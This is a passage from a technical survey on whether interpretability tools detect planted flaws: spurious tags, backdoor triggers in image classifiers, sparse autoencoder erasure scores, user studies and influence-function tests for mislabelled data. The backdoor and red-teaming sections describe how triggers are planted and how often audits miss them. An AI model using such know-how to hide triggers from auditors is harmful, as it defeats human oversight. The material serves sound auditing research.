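Those scores look less impressive next to the last column. Both columns measure how closely a network's maps resemble the same ideal map, but one network relies on the tag and the other doesn't. The gap between the two scores therefore matters more than either score alone, and it is never more than 0.21. For the gradient on dog photographs, the gap has the wrong sign, because the clean network's maps resembled the ideal map more (0.76) than the corrupted network's did (0.71).

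SSIM may again be part of the reason. An ideal map for a small tag is almost entirely black, so a dark map matches it nearly everywhere. If the tag covered a twentieth of the picture, a blank map would score roughly 0.9. Some of the false alarms may also reflect a real effect of the tag on the network. The spurious score shows that adding the tag rarely changes a clean network's prediction to the marked class, but the tag could still shift the output slightly, and the gradient would reflect that.

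Yang (2019) also found false alarms in an earlier benchmark, *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*. It compared pairs of models and pairs of inputs for which the relative importance of a feature was known, and some methods were more likely than others to give weight to unimportant features.

Blur was much harder to detect. The known-signal scores fell to between 0.13 and 0.35, and the paper concludes that the methods struggle with signals that have no distinct visible shape. However, another table in the appendix appears to report the same comparison for the hand X-rays with scores of 0.49 to 0.92, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

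### A signal the user doesn't know about

To confirm a suspicion about the tag with an explanation tool, a user has to explain an image that contains the tag and ask about the class that the tag marks. But a user who already suspects the tag hardly needs the tool. As Zhou and colleagues point out, the user can add the suspected signal to an image and see whether the prediction changes, which is how the spurious score works. Explanations would be most valuable for signals that nobody has thought of.

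The cause-for-concern measure is meant to capture this case, and the paper concludes from it that the methods fail to reveal an unknown tag or stripe. For the tag, that conclusion contradicts the paper's own definition, under which a low score is good. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients scored 0.32 to 0.42. The paper counts an SSIM of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak visual similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and above 0.75 as high, so with these three methods the two networks' maps of untagged images looked quite different. Only Guided Backpropagation, at 0.64 to 0.75, gave maps similar enough to support the claim. With blur, the other three methods scored even lower on all three tasks, at 0.22 to 0.38, which taken literally would make the blur easier to notice than the tag.

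The conclusion may still be right. A low score doesn't mean that a user would notice anything, because a user normally has one network and no clean one to compare it with. It is also unclear whether the tag caused the difference. As with the shuffled-label test, the paper gives no score for two clean networks, although the researchers trained five networks for each condition. The paper's user study is better evidence, because people who didn't know about the signal didn't reliably reject corrupted networks.

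The scenario is also stricter than "unknown" suggests, since cause for concern describes a user who has only untagged images, perhaps from another hospital. Every pre-puberty X-ray in the corrupted training set has the tag, so someone who browsed explanations of training images would come across it without looking for it.

### Concepts and influential training images

Adebayo and colleagues ran the same test on two other kinds of tool. One was TCAV, a concept method. The user collects images that show a concept and trains a linear classifier to separate the network's internal responses to them from its responses to other images. The classifier defines a direction in the space of those responses, and TCAV measures how the score for a class changes along it. For the hand images, the concepts were the parts that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the finger joints, plus the planted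 signals.

When the researchers tested the signal itself as a concept, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. It also raised fewer false alarms than feature attribution. When they looked only at the anatomical concepts, they found no statistically significant difference between the clean and the corrupted network. This doesn't show that the results were the same, but it gives no reason to think that a user who hadn't tested the tag would have noticed it.

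A method called ACE avoids the need to name a concept by cutting images into segments and treating these as candidate concepts. The concept test can then only check signals that the segmentation picks out. In the researchers' trial, the segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of images and didn't work for the stripes or the blur.

The other tool ranked training images by their influence on a prediction. For test images with the signal, the top-ranked training images also had it more often when the network was corrupted. This held for all three signals, including the blur, which feature attribution and TCAV had missed. However, the number of top-ranked images in the same class as the test image, a common quality check, also rose because the signal marks a single class. This could lead a user to trust the corrupted network more.

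Another caveat is that, to save computation, the researchers calculated influence on a simple linear model that imitated the network. The linear model's outputs had a correlation of 0.87 with the network's.

The 2020 paper had reported something similar in an appendix. For test images with a planted background, 91% of the most influential 1% of training images also had one. Readers can't tell how this compares with chance without knowing the share of such images in the whole training set. If every bird and dog had a planted background, as in the main experiment, a random ranking would do at least as well.

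### Forcing the network to use the signal

Zhou and colleagues designed a test in which an accurate network must rely on the planted signal. They first weakened the link between the images and the labels by keeping each label with probability r and flipping it otherwise. With two classes, the expected accuracy of a network that uses only the original features is then at most max(r, 1 − r). Next, they planted a signal that matches the new labels. At r = 0.5 the new labels are random, so any accuracy well above 50% has to come from the signal.

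They trained 100 networks to distinguish pairs of similar bird species, each with one of five signals: a watermark, a blurred edge, a dimmed centre, a stripe of shifted colour or a stripe of noise. Seventy of the networks got more than 95% of test images right, and the researchers examined the maps of those. If sᵢ is the score of pixel i and F is the region where the signal can appear, the share of the attribution that falls on the signal is

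Σ_{i∈F} |sᵢ| / Σᵢ |sᵢ|

The region's share of the attribution should be close to 100%, but none of the five methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best. It estimates each feature's Shapley value, which is the feature's average contribution when features are added in random order. When the region covered 40% of the image, SHAP gave it 69% of the attribution on average, compared with the 40% it would get from a map of random scores.

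The methods also failed to track how much the network relied on the signal. As accuracy rose during training, the share on the signal should have risen too, but it did so clearly only for SHAP with the watermark. In another experiment, the researchers varied r. When r is above 0.5 the bird itself carries some information about the label, and a network may divide its reliance between the two. The Shapley value still sets a minimum for the signal's share. For a network with accuracy p, it is

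(2p − r − 0.5)/(2p − 1)

which is 1.5 − r for a perfect network. At r = 0.7, for example, at least 80% of the credit should go to the signal. Many maps fell short of the minimum, including those from SHAP, which is supposed to approximate Shapley values.

The measure is harsh because faint scores across the rest of the picture add up. Someone who looks only at the brightest spots may do better than a figure of 69% suggests.

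The region F includes places where a signal could have been but isn't. If only one species has a watermark, the absence of a watermark is good evidence for the other species, so a correct map may highlight an empty corner. Likewise, a perfect map of an untagged X-ray could highlight the spot where the tag would have been, giving even an uninformed user a clue. In practice, most methods detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

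### Planted words

Scoring only the top of an explanation is easier with text, because one can count words. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted made-up words in film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, a single word determines the label. In another, the word affects the label only if a second planted word is also present. In a third, two words always appear together and their order determines the label. They also put single words from the pairs into ordinary examples without changing the label, so that one planted word alone would not reveal it.

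The manipulation check used test examples whose labels depended only on the planted words. The corrupted networks were right more than 99% of the time and the clean networks 50% of the time, so the corrupted networks' accuracy must have come from the planted words.

For each method, Bastings and colleagues measured what share of the planted words ranked first, or in the top two when a pair was planted. They tested BERT and an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text word by word. The table gives the range over three data sets. LIME hides random words and fits a simple linear model to the changes in the network's output.

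| Method | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words | BERT, one word | BERT, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (length) | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.00 | 0.71–0.87 | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 |

The plain gradient was the best method for BERT and close to the worst for the LSTM, where it typically found one word of a pair and missed the other. Gradient times input was perfect on single words in the LSTM and poor on everything in BERT. Success with one network and one kind of signal is therefore weak evidence that a method will work with another combination.

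Small choices within a method mattered just as much. A network represents each word as a list of numbers, so the gradient for a word is also a list, which must be reduced to a single score. The table uses the list's Euclidean length. Averaging the entries instead, which lets positive and negative values cancel, reduced the gradient's precision on BERT to between 0.34 and 0.46. The Integrated Gradients figures use a baseline of mask or unknown-word tokens. With a baseline of zeros, the method did no better on BERT than gradient times input. Since every figure comes from a single training run, small differences in the table may be due to chance.

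Zhou and colleagues tested attention weights, which some networks use to combine information from different words and which people sometimes treat as explanations. They gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network reached 97% accuracy, which it could only do by using the articles. Articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 8.6% of the attention, or 10.3% on average over 11 training runs. A person reading the weights would not have found the signal. This doesn't prove that attention is meaningless, because the network had already mixed information from neighbouring words before it applied the weights, so some of the weight on "beer" may reflect the article before it.

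Models that first select a few words and then classify the text from those words alone did much better. With one exception, they selected almost exactly the articles. But when only the articles in one half of each review matched the label, some models also selected useless articles from the other half.

### Removing a spurious signal with a sparse autoencoder

Researchers have adapted the idea to sparse autoencoders, which split a language model's internal state into latents. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) introduced a score for spurious correlation removal, and Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) included it among the eight measures they used to compare more than 200 autoencoders in *SAEBench*.

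The researchers first train a probe to recognise a profession from the language model's internal state. In the probe's training data, profession and gender coincide (every doctor might be a man), so the probe learns both. The researchers then find the latents most closely associated with gender, set them to zero, and measure how much better the probe recognises the profession. If a few latents capture gender cleanly, removing them should remove the bias.

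The corruption is in the probe's data, and the language model is unchanged. Someone also has to specify gender as the unwanted signal before choosing the latents, so the task resembles the known-signal test for images. It measures whether an autoencoder can isolate a known signal but doesn't show whether the autoencoder would reveal an unsuspected one.

Matryoshka autoencoders, which learn broad and narrow concepts in nested dictionaries, did best on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model. Most other designs got worse as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that large dictionaries split one concept into many narrow latents, so removing a fixed number of them leaves much of the concept in place. Matryoshka autoencoders showed no such advantage on the much smaller Pythia-160M, perhaps because that model represents professions and gender less clearly.

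The score has since failed a test in which the true features were known. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026), who also co-wrote SAEBench, built artificial activations from 16,384 known features and trained 35 autoencoders on them. Chanin then added a perfect autoencoder made from the true features. With ten latents removed, the perfect autoencoder scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained ones. Among the trained ones, the rank correlation between the score and how closely the dictionary matched the true features was 0.65 with ten latents removed. With 500 removed, it was −0.64, so better autoencoders tended to score worse.

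This may be because a perfect dictionary needs only one latent to represent the unwanted feature. The rule removes ten or 500 latents anyway, and the extra deletions can only destroy information that the probe needs. A worse dictionary spreads the feature over many latents, so it can benefit more from the extra deletions.

On Gemma-2-2B, Chanin found that the score with 500 latents removed fell during training, which would suggest that an untrained autoencoder is better than a trained one. With ten removed, it fell for two of the four autoencoders. In the 2024 paper, which removed 50 latents at a different layer of the same model, the score instead rose with training on average. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using the score. The Matryoshka design also did well on several of SAEBench's other measures, so this score isn't the only evidence for it, but the size of its lead in removing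 spurious signals is hard to interpret.

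## Do people notice the flaw when shown the tool's output?

Similarity scores don't measure whether a person reading the explanation notices the flaw. A map can put most of its weight on a planted background without changing anyone's mind about the model, so Adebayo and colleagues included an experiment with people in both their 2020 and 2022 studies.

### Would you sell this model?

For the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues recruited 54 people through a university mailing list. More than 80% had some experience with machine learning. Each played a quality tester at a start-up that sells animal classifiers. They saw photographs of dogs, each with the model's predicted breed and a saliency map, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether the model was ready to sell. They also gave a reason, either from a list of four or in their own words.

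All the models sorted dogs into ten breeds. To plant a spurious signal, the researchers gave each breed its own background, such as a canyon for beagles, both in the training images and in the pictures that participants saw. The paper reports these median ratings:

| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Planted backgrounds | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

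The model trained on wrong labels was easy to reject. According to the appendix, the researchers randomised all of its training labels, although the main text discusses it alongside the experiment with 10% flipped labels. With ten breeds, such a model is right about one time in ten. Participants overwhelmingly gave its wrong predictions as their reason for rejecting it, so they didn't need the maps. The result doesn't show whether people would catch a model with 10% of its training labels wrong.

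SmoothGrad's median rating of 2 in that row is probably an error. The appendix gives its mean rating as 1.31, but if the median were 2, at least half the ratings would be 2 or higher and the mean couldn't be below 1.5. The 2 may be the median for Integrated Gradients, which had a mean of 1.94.

The model with planted backgrounds is the best test of the maps, because its predictions presumably revealed little about the flaw. Participants judged it on pictures with the same backgrounds as its training images, so it presumably named most breeds correctly. With each kind of map, most participants said that it hadn't highlighted the part of the image they expected, and with two of the three methods the median rating fell from 4 to 2. But the ratings varied widely, and some people would still have sold the model. For this model, the paper's abstract is therefore too sweeping when it says that people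 failed to identify defective models from the maps and relied mainly on predictions.

With Integrated Gradients, the mean rating was 2.81 for the clean model and 3.05 for the corrupted one, so these maps did not help people notice the flaw. With the other two methods, the corrupted model's mean was 1.5 to 1.8 points below the clean model's. This difference between methods suggests that people did not judge by the predictions alone. Yet Integrated Gradients had the highest score of all 15 methods on the first background mask in the birds-and-dogs experiment, so a good mask score is evidently a poor guide to whether people will notice the flaw.

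Adebayo and colleagues note that the participants may have relied on predictions because they could recognise the breeds themselves. It is unclear whether people would do the same on a task they know nothing about.

### Warning people in advance

The 2022 study had 200 participants and added a control group that saw only the model's predictions. The other groups also saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV concept scores, or the most influential training images. Adebayo and colleagues warned a randomly chosen subset of participants about possible spurious signals. They call the participants practitioners, but only 51 were machine-learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 had no familiarity with the field.

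The table shows participants' median answers, on the same five-point scale, when asked whether they would recommend the model for deployment. Asterisks mark results that the paper reports as statistically significant, apparently compared with the control group.

| Shown to participants | Clean, no warning | Clean, warning | Corrupted, no warning | Corrupted, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4* | 4* | 3* | 3 |
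| TCAV | 4* | 3 | 3* | 2* |
| Influential training images | 3* | 3 | 3* | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

People rejected the corrupted model only when they had both a warning and TCAV scores. This may be because TCAV gives each concept a name and a score. Someone warned about a hospital tag can look up the score for "tag", while someone reading a saliency map has to decide whether a bright patch in the corner matters.

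The paper concludes that no method was effective without a warning, which is true if "effective" means that people rejected the model. The explanations did affect ratings, however. Unwarned people who saw only predictions rated both models 4. With SmoothGrad or TCAV, they rated the corrupted model 3, one point below the clean one. With the influential training images, they rated both models 3, which looks more like general doubt than detection of the flaw.

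The TCAV result is also less impressive when compared with the ratings for the clean model. The warning lowered the corrupted model's median rating from 3 to 2, but it lowered the clean model's from 4 to 3, so people may have become more suspicious of both models. I would not rely heavily on any one-point gap, though, because warned people who saw only predictions rated the corrupted model one point *higher* than the clean one.

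### What a median rating hides

The median is 3 if all 25 people answer 3. It is also 3 if 12 answer 1, 12 answer 5 and one answers 3, even though nearly half the group then firmly rejected the model. Even a median of 2 guarantees only that at least half the ratings were 2 or lower. A company that lets a single tester approve a model needs to know what share of testers would approve a bad one, which the median doesn't show.

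Medians on a five-point scale also move in jumps. In the 2022 table, unwarned people's median rating of the clean model was 4 both with SmoothGrad and with predictions alone, although the paper marks the SmoothGrad result as significant. Its tests compared means, which can differ when the medians are equal. But a few extreme raters can't shift a median much, and using one doesn't require assuming that the step from 1 to 2 means as much as the step from 3 to 4.

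A person's rating of a model is also an unreliable sign of whether they noticed its flaw. Someone could notice that a model relies on backgrounds and still think it good enough to sell, because every prediction on the screen is right. Someone else could reject the model for an unrelated reason. Asking people to identify the flaw avoids this problem.

### Picking the trigger from eight options

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 backdoors in ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. Four were triggered by small pasted pictures, such as a smiley, and four by styles, which redraw the whole photograph in a texture like elephant skin. The last four were triggered by ordinary objects already in the photograph, so that a fork, for example, made the network classify the photograph as "cicada". On new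 images, the pasted and style triggers worked 82% to 100% of the time, and the ordinary objects 31% to 43%.

The researchers mainly tested feature synthesis, which generates images that push the network towards a chosen class. An auditor can use it without any pictures that contain the trigger. If the network has learned to treat forks as a sign of cicadas, some of the images generated for "cicada" may look like forks.

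One study tested nine methods, seven from earlier work and two of its own, by surveying 1,000 people. Each person saw ten images per backdoor and chose the trigger from eight options. A separate group of 100 people saw the output of each method, and a tenth group saw the output of all nine. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The tenth group did best, at 49% according to *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, though its lead over the best single methods was not statistically significant. Some methods showed no convincing sign of working, and none worked in general on triggers that change an image's style. CLIP, a model that matches images with text, took the same test and did worse than people.

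Some of the 49% comes from lucky guesses. If a share k of the answers came from people who recognised the trigger and the rest were random guesses, then k + (1 − k)/8 = 0.49, which makes k about 42%.

Even that may be too high, because people pick the option that looks most like what they are shown rather than guessing at random. Casper and colleagues suspect that this sometimes favoured the right answer by accident. For some style triggers, one method, TABOR, produced what was essentially noise, but the noise may have looked more like the correct texture than like the alternatives. They compared their results only with the 12.5% expected from random guessing. A negative control would help, such as giving another group the same questions with images generated from a clean network.

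### Feature attribution on the same backdoors

Casper and colleagues also ran 16 feature attribution methods on pictures that contained a pasted trigger, using ResNet-50 and a second network. They measured how well each method's attribution map correlated with the trigger's true position. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the image and records how the output changes, consistently beat an edge detector. Five other methods beat the edge detector on average, by modest amounts.

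The paper concludes that feature synthesis achieves more with less data. The point about data seems fair, but the two sets of results aren't directly comparable, because the survey participants never saw the attribution maps.

### From multiple choice to open search

Multiple choice makes the task easier, even after correcting for guessing. The right answer is among the options, so a vague resemblance to the tool's output may be enough to pick it out. Participants also don't have to work out whether the network has a backdoor, or which of the 1,000 classes it leads to.

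Casper and colleagues chose wrong options that resemble the trigger in colour or meaning. In a real search, the most tempting wrong answers are things that normally go with the class, and the test also leaves out this difficulty. A tool that generates images for "punching bag" may well produce boxing gloves, and the user has to realise that the gloves are a legitimate association and not the planted one.

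A competition that ended in March 2024 tested both kinds of task. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports that Yun and colleagues set a new record on the multiple-choice test by modifying one of the 2023 methods, which trains an image generator to produce patches that fool the network. Across the 2023 study and the competition, several methods helped people find the pasted and ordinary-object triggers, but the style triggers remained hard to find.

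For the open search, the organisers hid four more backdoors in the network, with a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant as triggers. Teams could use any method and had one guess per trigger. MIT CSAIL's *Challenges and Prizes* page lists two teams that identified all four triggers, two that identified three and one that identified one. The team with one correct answer guessed "boxing gloves" for the punching-bag backdoor, whose trigger was the potted plant.

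Both teams with a perfect score compared the corrupted network with a clean one, which helps to separate planted associations from normal ones. Nicolson's entry, TextCAVs, adapts TCAV so that users can specify a concept by name, without example images. Nicolson had a language model suggest words related to each class, then ranked them by how much more sensitive the corrupted network was to them than the clean one. This largely removes the need for a user to think of the right concept in advance, provided that the list includes the right word and a clean network is available.

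These results are much better than 49%, but the searchers were tool developers, not survey participants. Unlike a typical auditor, they also knew that there were four backdoors, that ordinary objects triggered them, and which class each one led to.

### Recent studies with people

No user study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have corrupted a model's training data and then asked people to find the flaw with an analysis tool. Researchers still sometimes assume that people would find it. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models* (2025) planted coughs in the recordings used to train an emotion classifier. The explanations located the coughs with a score of 0.92, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The paper infers that the explanations would reveal the problem to a developer who didn't know about it, but the 2022 user study calls that inference into question.

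*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes an earlier experiment in which people tried to predict a classifier's answers. Those who received uninformative explanations did worse than those who received none. The tasks included telling huskies from wolves, with a classifier trained on biased images.

In the closest recent study, *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), Correll, Havens and Nourani wrote the flaw into a model by hand. The model predicts that Black men will fail the bar exam and that everyone else will pass. They divided 83 people into three groups and gave each group a different amount of accurate but mostly irrelevant information about the model. The group with the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the others.

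The researchers deliberately left out feature importance scores, which would have exposed the rule, so the study did not test whether a working tool helps. It does show that extra detail can make people trust a bad model more. In the group given the least information, 12 of 28 people raised a problem with race or gender, a higher share than in either other group. Nobody in any group fully worked out what the model was using.

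## Can influence functions find wrongly labelled examples?

Influence functions score training examples instead of parts of an input. A common way to test them is to flip some labels and check whether the flipped examples get high scores. They often do, but this may be weak evidence that the scores measure influence, because in simple cases ranking the examples by their loss gives the same order.

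### Deriving the formula

The idea of estimating a training example's effect without retraining comes from statistics. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted it to modern machine learning.

Let R(θ) be the average loss over n training examples, and let θ̂ be the parameters that minimise it. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

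R(θ) + εL(z, θ)

Call the new minimum θ̂(ε). The gradient at a minimum is zero, so

∇R(θ̂(ε)) + ε∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

This holds for every small ε, so the left side doesn't change as ε changes, and its derivative with respect to ε is also zero. At ε = 0 that derivative is

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0

where H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of R. Solving for the change in the parameters gives

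dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂)

Removing z is the same as setting ε to −1/n, so it moves the parameters by about H⁻¹∇L(z)/n. By the chain rule, the loss on a query q then rises by about

(1/n) ∇L(q)ᵀH⁻¹∇L(z)

This is the score I(z, q) from the first section, divided by n. (Koh and Liang use the opposite sign, so in some papers harmful examples have positive scores.)

The formula is easy to check when the model is a single number θ and the loss on each data point x is ½(θ − x)². The best θ, written θ̂, is the mean of the n data points, and H is 1. The formula predicts that removing x will move the mean by (θ̂ − x)/n. The true shift is (θ̂ − x)/(n − 1), so with 100 data points the estimate is 1% too small.

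### Assumptions and repairs

The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability, satisfies both conditions given a penalty on large weights and enough training. Koh and Liang removed MNIST images one at a time from such a model's training set and retrained it each time. The actual changes in loss closely matched those predicted by influence functions.

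Neural networks satisfy neither condition. They have many minima, and training usually stops before it reaches one. H may then have directions of zero or negative curvature, in which case its inverse doesn't exist or gives misleading results. The usual fix is damping, which replaces H with H + λI for a small λ. This has the same effect as penalising movement away from the trained parameters. Many researchers also replace H with the Gauss-Newton Hessian, which treats the network's output as a linear function of its parameters near their current values and never has negative curvature. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses both.

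*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* describes two approximations for networks where H is too big to invert. LiSSA approximates the product H⁻¹∇L(q) in many small steps without storing H. EK-FAC handles each layer separately and approximates that layer's part of H with two much smaller matrices.

A cheaper option is to drop H altogether and use the product of the two gradients, ∇L(q)·∇L(z). TracIn, a method that Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, applies this product throughout training. If a training step uses example z with step size η, the loss on q falls by about η∇L(q)·∇L(z). Adding up these reductions over every step that used z gives its total contribution. Nobody wants to store the parameters at every step, so in practice TracIn uses a few saved copies of the model, called checkpoints:

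TracIn(z, q) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(q, θᵢ)·∇L(z, θᵢ)

Here θᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint i. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that using only selected checkpoints may make the estimate less accurate.

TracIn and influence functions measure different things. If the training data contains two copies of the same picture, deleting one changes almost nothing, so each has little influence in the leave-one-out sense. But both copies lowered the loss during training, so TracIn assigns influence to both.

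### Self-influence and the standard test

The self-influence of a training example z is its influence on its own loss, I(z, z). It estimates how much worse the model would do on z if z had not been in the training data. A correctly labelled 7 should have a low score, because the model can learn the same thing from thousands of other 7s. If the 7 is labelled as a 2, the score should be high, because little else in the training data would lead the model to predict "2" for it.

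To test this, researchers flip a fraction of the labels, usually 10%, and train a model on the corrupted data. They then rank the training examples by self-influence and count how many of the flipped ones appear near the top. With 10% flipped, a perfect ranking puts all of them in the first 10% of the list, and a random ranking puts 10% of them there.

Koh and Liang ran the test on 4,147 emails from the Enron spam collection, using logistic regression on the words in each email. Over 40 repeats with different flipped labels, checking the emails with the highest self-influence first found the flipped ones faster than checking at random or starting with the highest training loss.

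Garima and colleagues made the errors more realistic. They first trained a network on correct data, then gave 10% of the examples the wrong label to which this network assigned the highest probability. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, retraining on the altered labels lowered test accuracy from 93.4% to 87.0%. The top 20% of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, compared with less than 50% for influence functions and for a third attribution method.

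Later results vary widely. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues used influence functions to find over 80% of the wrong labels in a small MNIST set by checking 20% of the examples. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) reports that on part of CIFAR-10, with influence functions, 75% of the examples had to be checked to find that many, barely better than checking in random order.

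Recent comparisons mostly show smaller gaps between methods. With 20% of MNIST labels wrong, *f-INE* (2025) reports that its new method performed about as well as TracIn, 3.83% better than influence functions and 13.85% better than TRAK, another attribution method. *Integrated Influence* (2025) reports similar scores for all the methods it tested on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* also repeated the test in 2025, with 10% of labels changed at random and between 10% and 50% of the data inspected. Its more interesting experiment used MNIST without planted errors. The researchers judged 16 of the 20 images with the highest self-influence to be wrongly labelled or ambiguous. Some of the 3s, for example, looked more like malformed 8s. This suggests that the method can find natural errors too, although an ambiguous digit may still have the right label.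 The paper also doesn't report how many such images would be in the top 20 if the data were ranked by loss instead.

### Why loss can give the same ranking

If a logistic regression model gives probability p to an example's label, the loss is −log p, and its gradient has length (1 − p)‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the input vector. Without the Hessian, self-influence is the squared length of the gradient, (1 − p)²‖x‖². If all inputs have the same length, only the factor (1 − p)² varies between examples.

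| Example | Probability of its given label | Loss | (1 − p)² | Compared with the correct example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 1 |
| Flipped label, not memorised | 0.05 | 3.00 | 0.9025 | 361 times |
| Flipped label, memorised | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.0100 | 4 times |

At first, the flipped example's score is 361 times that of the correct one. The ratio drops to 4 once the model has memorised the wrong label. If the model went on to give the wrong label a probability of 0.97, the flipped example would rank below the correct one.

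Loss and self-influence both fall as p, the model's confidence in the given label, rises. Ranking these examples by highest loss, highest self-influence or lowest p therefore gives the same order, so the gradient calculation adds no information here beyond the model's predictions.

Including the Hessian changes the score to (1 − p)² · xᵀH⁻¹x, and the second factor is large for inputs that differ from the rest of the training data. If a wrongly labelled email contains a word that appears in no other email, the model can fit the wrong label by adjusting that word's weight, so the loss is low. But no other email constrains that weight, so xᵀH⁻¹x is high. If xᵀH⁻¹x were 100 times its usual value, the memorised example in the table would score 400 times as high as the correct one instead of 4 times. This is probably why Koh and Liang's ranking beat the ranking by loss, since they also used logistic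 regression.

Statisticians knew about this problem long before neural networks. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) recount in *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* that early methods for linear regression treated the data point with the largest residual, the gap between prediction and label, as the most likely outlier. Cook and Weisberg later proved that a different point may be the most likely outlier under other assumptions about the errors.

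### Memorisation in the CIFAR-10 test

Memorisation may also explain why influence functions did so badly on CIFAR-10 in 2020. The network fitted 99.6% of its training labels, although 10% of them had been flipped. Even if every label it missed was a flipped one, it had learned 96% of the flipped labels. Influence functions use only the final parameters, where the gradients for memorised examples are tiny.

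One possible reason is that the layers below the last one learned to represent a deer mislabelled as a frog much like a real frog, in which case the Hessian factor would no longer mark it as unusual. A poor approximation of the inverse Hessian can't be the reason, because Garima and colleagues computed it exactly for the last layer, the only layer they analysed.

TracIn added up scores from checkpoints saved from the 30th pass through the data onward. Some of these checkpoints presumably came before the network had memorised most of the wrong labels, when the flipped examples still had large gradients.

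This advantage may not depend on gradients. TracIn also used only the last layer here, and the last layer of a classifier is essentially a logistic regression on the features from the layers below. TracIn's self-influence score is therefore the squared prediction error times the squared length of the features, summed over the checkpoints. A plain record of how wrong the network was about each example during training might do nearly as well. Garima and colleagues compared TracIn only with two other attribution methods, so their experiment can't rule this out.

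### What a pass proves

If self-influence beats random inspection at finding wrongly labelled examples, it is useful for cleaning data, but that result is weaker evidence that the method can trace a prediction to its causes. MNIST has 60,000 training images, which form 3.6 billion ordered pairs, and each pair has a score for how much the first image influences the model's loss on the second. The test uses only the 60,000 scores for an image's influence on its own loss, so a method could pass even if every other score were wrong.

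Ranking examples by loss can do well on this test, even though it involves no query and so can't identify which examples led to a particular prediction. This makes it a good negative control for attribution, but many researchers leave it out. Bae and colleagues compared their rankings only with random inspection. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* says that self-influence has a better theoretical grounding than loss, but reports no test comparing the two. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022), which deals with models built from many small decision trees, includes a ranking by loss and calls it "simple but effective".

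Measuring influence on other examples makes the test more demanding. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* ranked training images by their average influence on the test images that the model got wrong. Images with flipped labels tended to be scored as more harmful, both on MNIST and on a set of chest X-rays. However, an example with a high loss has a large gradient, so it can have a large influence on almost any prediction. When Garima and colleagues looked for the training examples behind individual predictions, misclassified examples kept turning up for many different queries, so the researchers filtered them out.

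The choice of settings can also make a method look better than it would in practice. *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) divides each self-influence score by the sum of the highest scores. It uses the 10 highest for one network and the 100 highest for another, because those numbers worked best for detecting the planted errors. Someone looking for unknown errors couldn't choose the number this way.

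Random flips are also easier to find than many real mistakes. If an annotator labels one husky as a wolf, that label conflicts with the labels on the other huskies. But when a faulty rule labels every husky in the snow as a wolf, the wrong labels are consistent with each other, so removing one changes little, and both self-influence and loss would be low. George, Nodet and colleagues (2024), in *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models*, therefore tested detection methods on errors from imperfect labelling rules as well as on random ones. They also found that most existing methods probe a trained model in one of a few basic ways, and can be described with four building blocks.

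### Do the estimates match retraining?

The more direct test is to remove an example, retrain, and compare the result with the estimate. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, did this for networks of increasing size. They started with a tiny network for classifying irises, where they could compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 with weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56.

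On MNIST, the correlation for the test image with the highest loss was 0.87 in a network with 2,600 parameters and 0.22 in the much larger ResNet-50. Both networks used weight decay, but on CIFAR-10 several networks did better without it. The estimates were also much better for the most influential training examples than for those with low scores.

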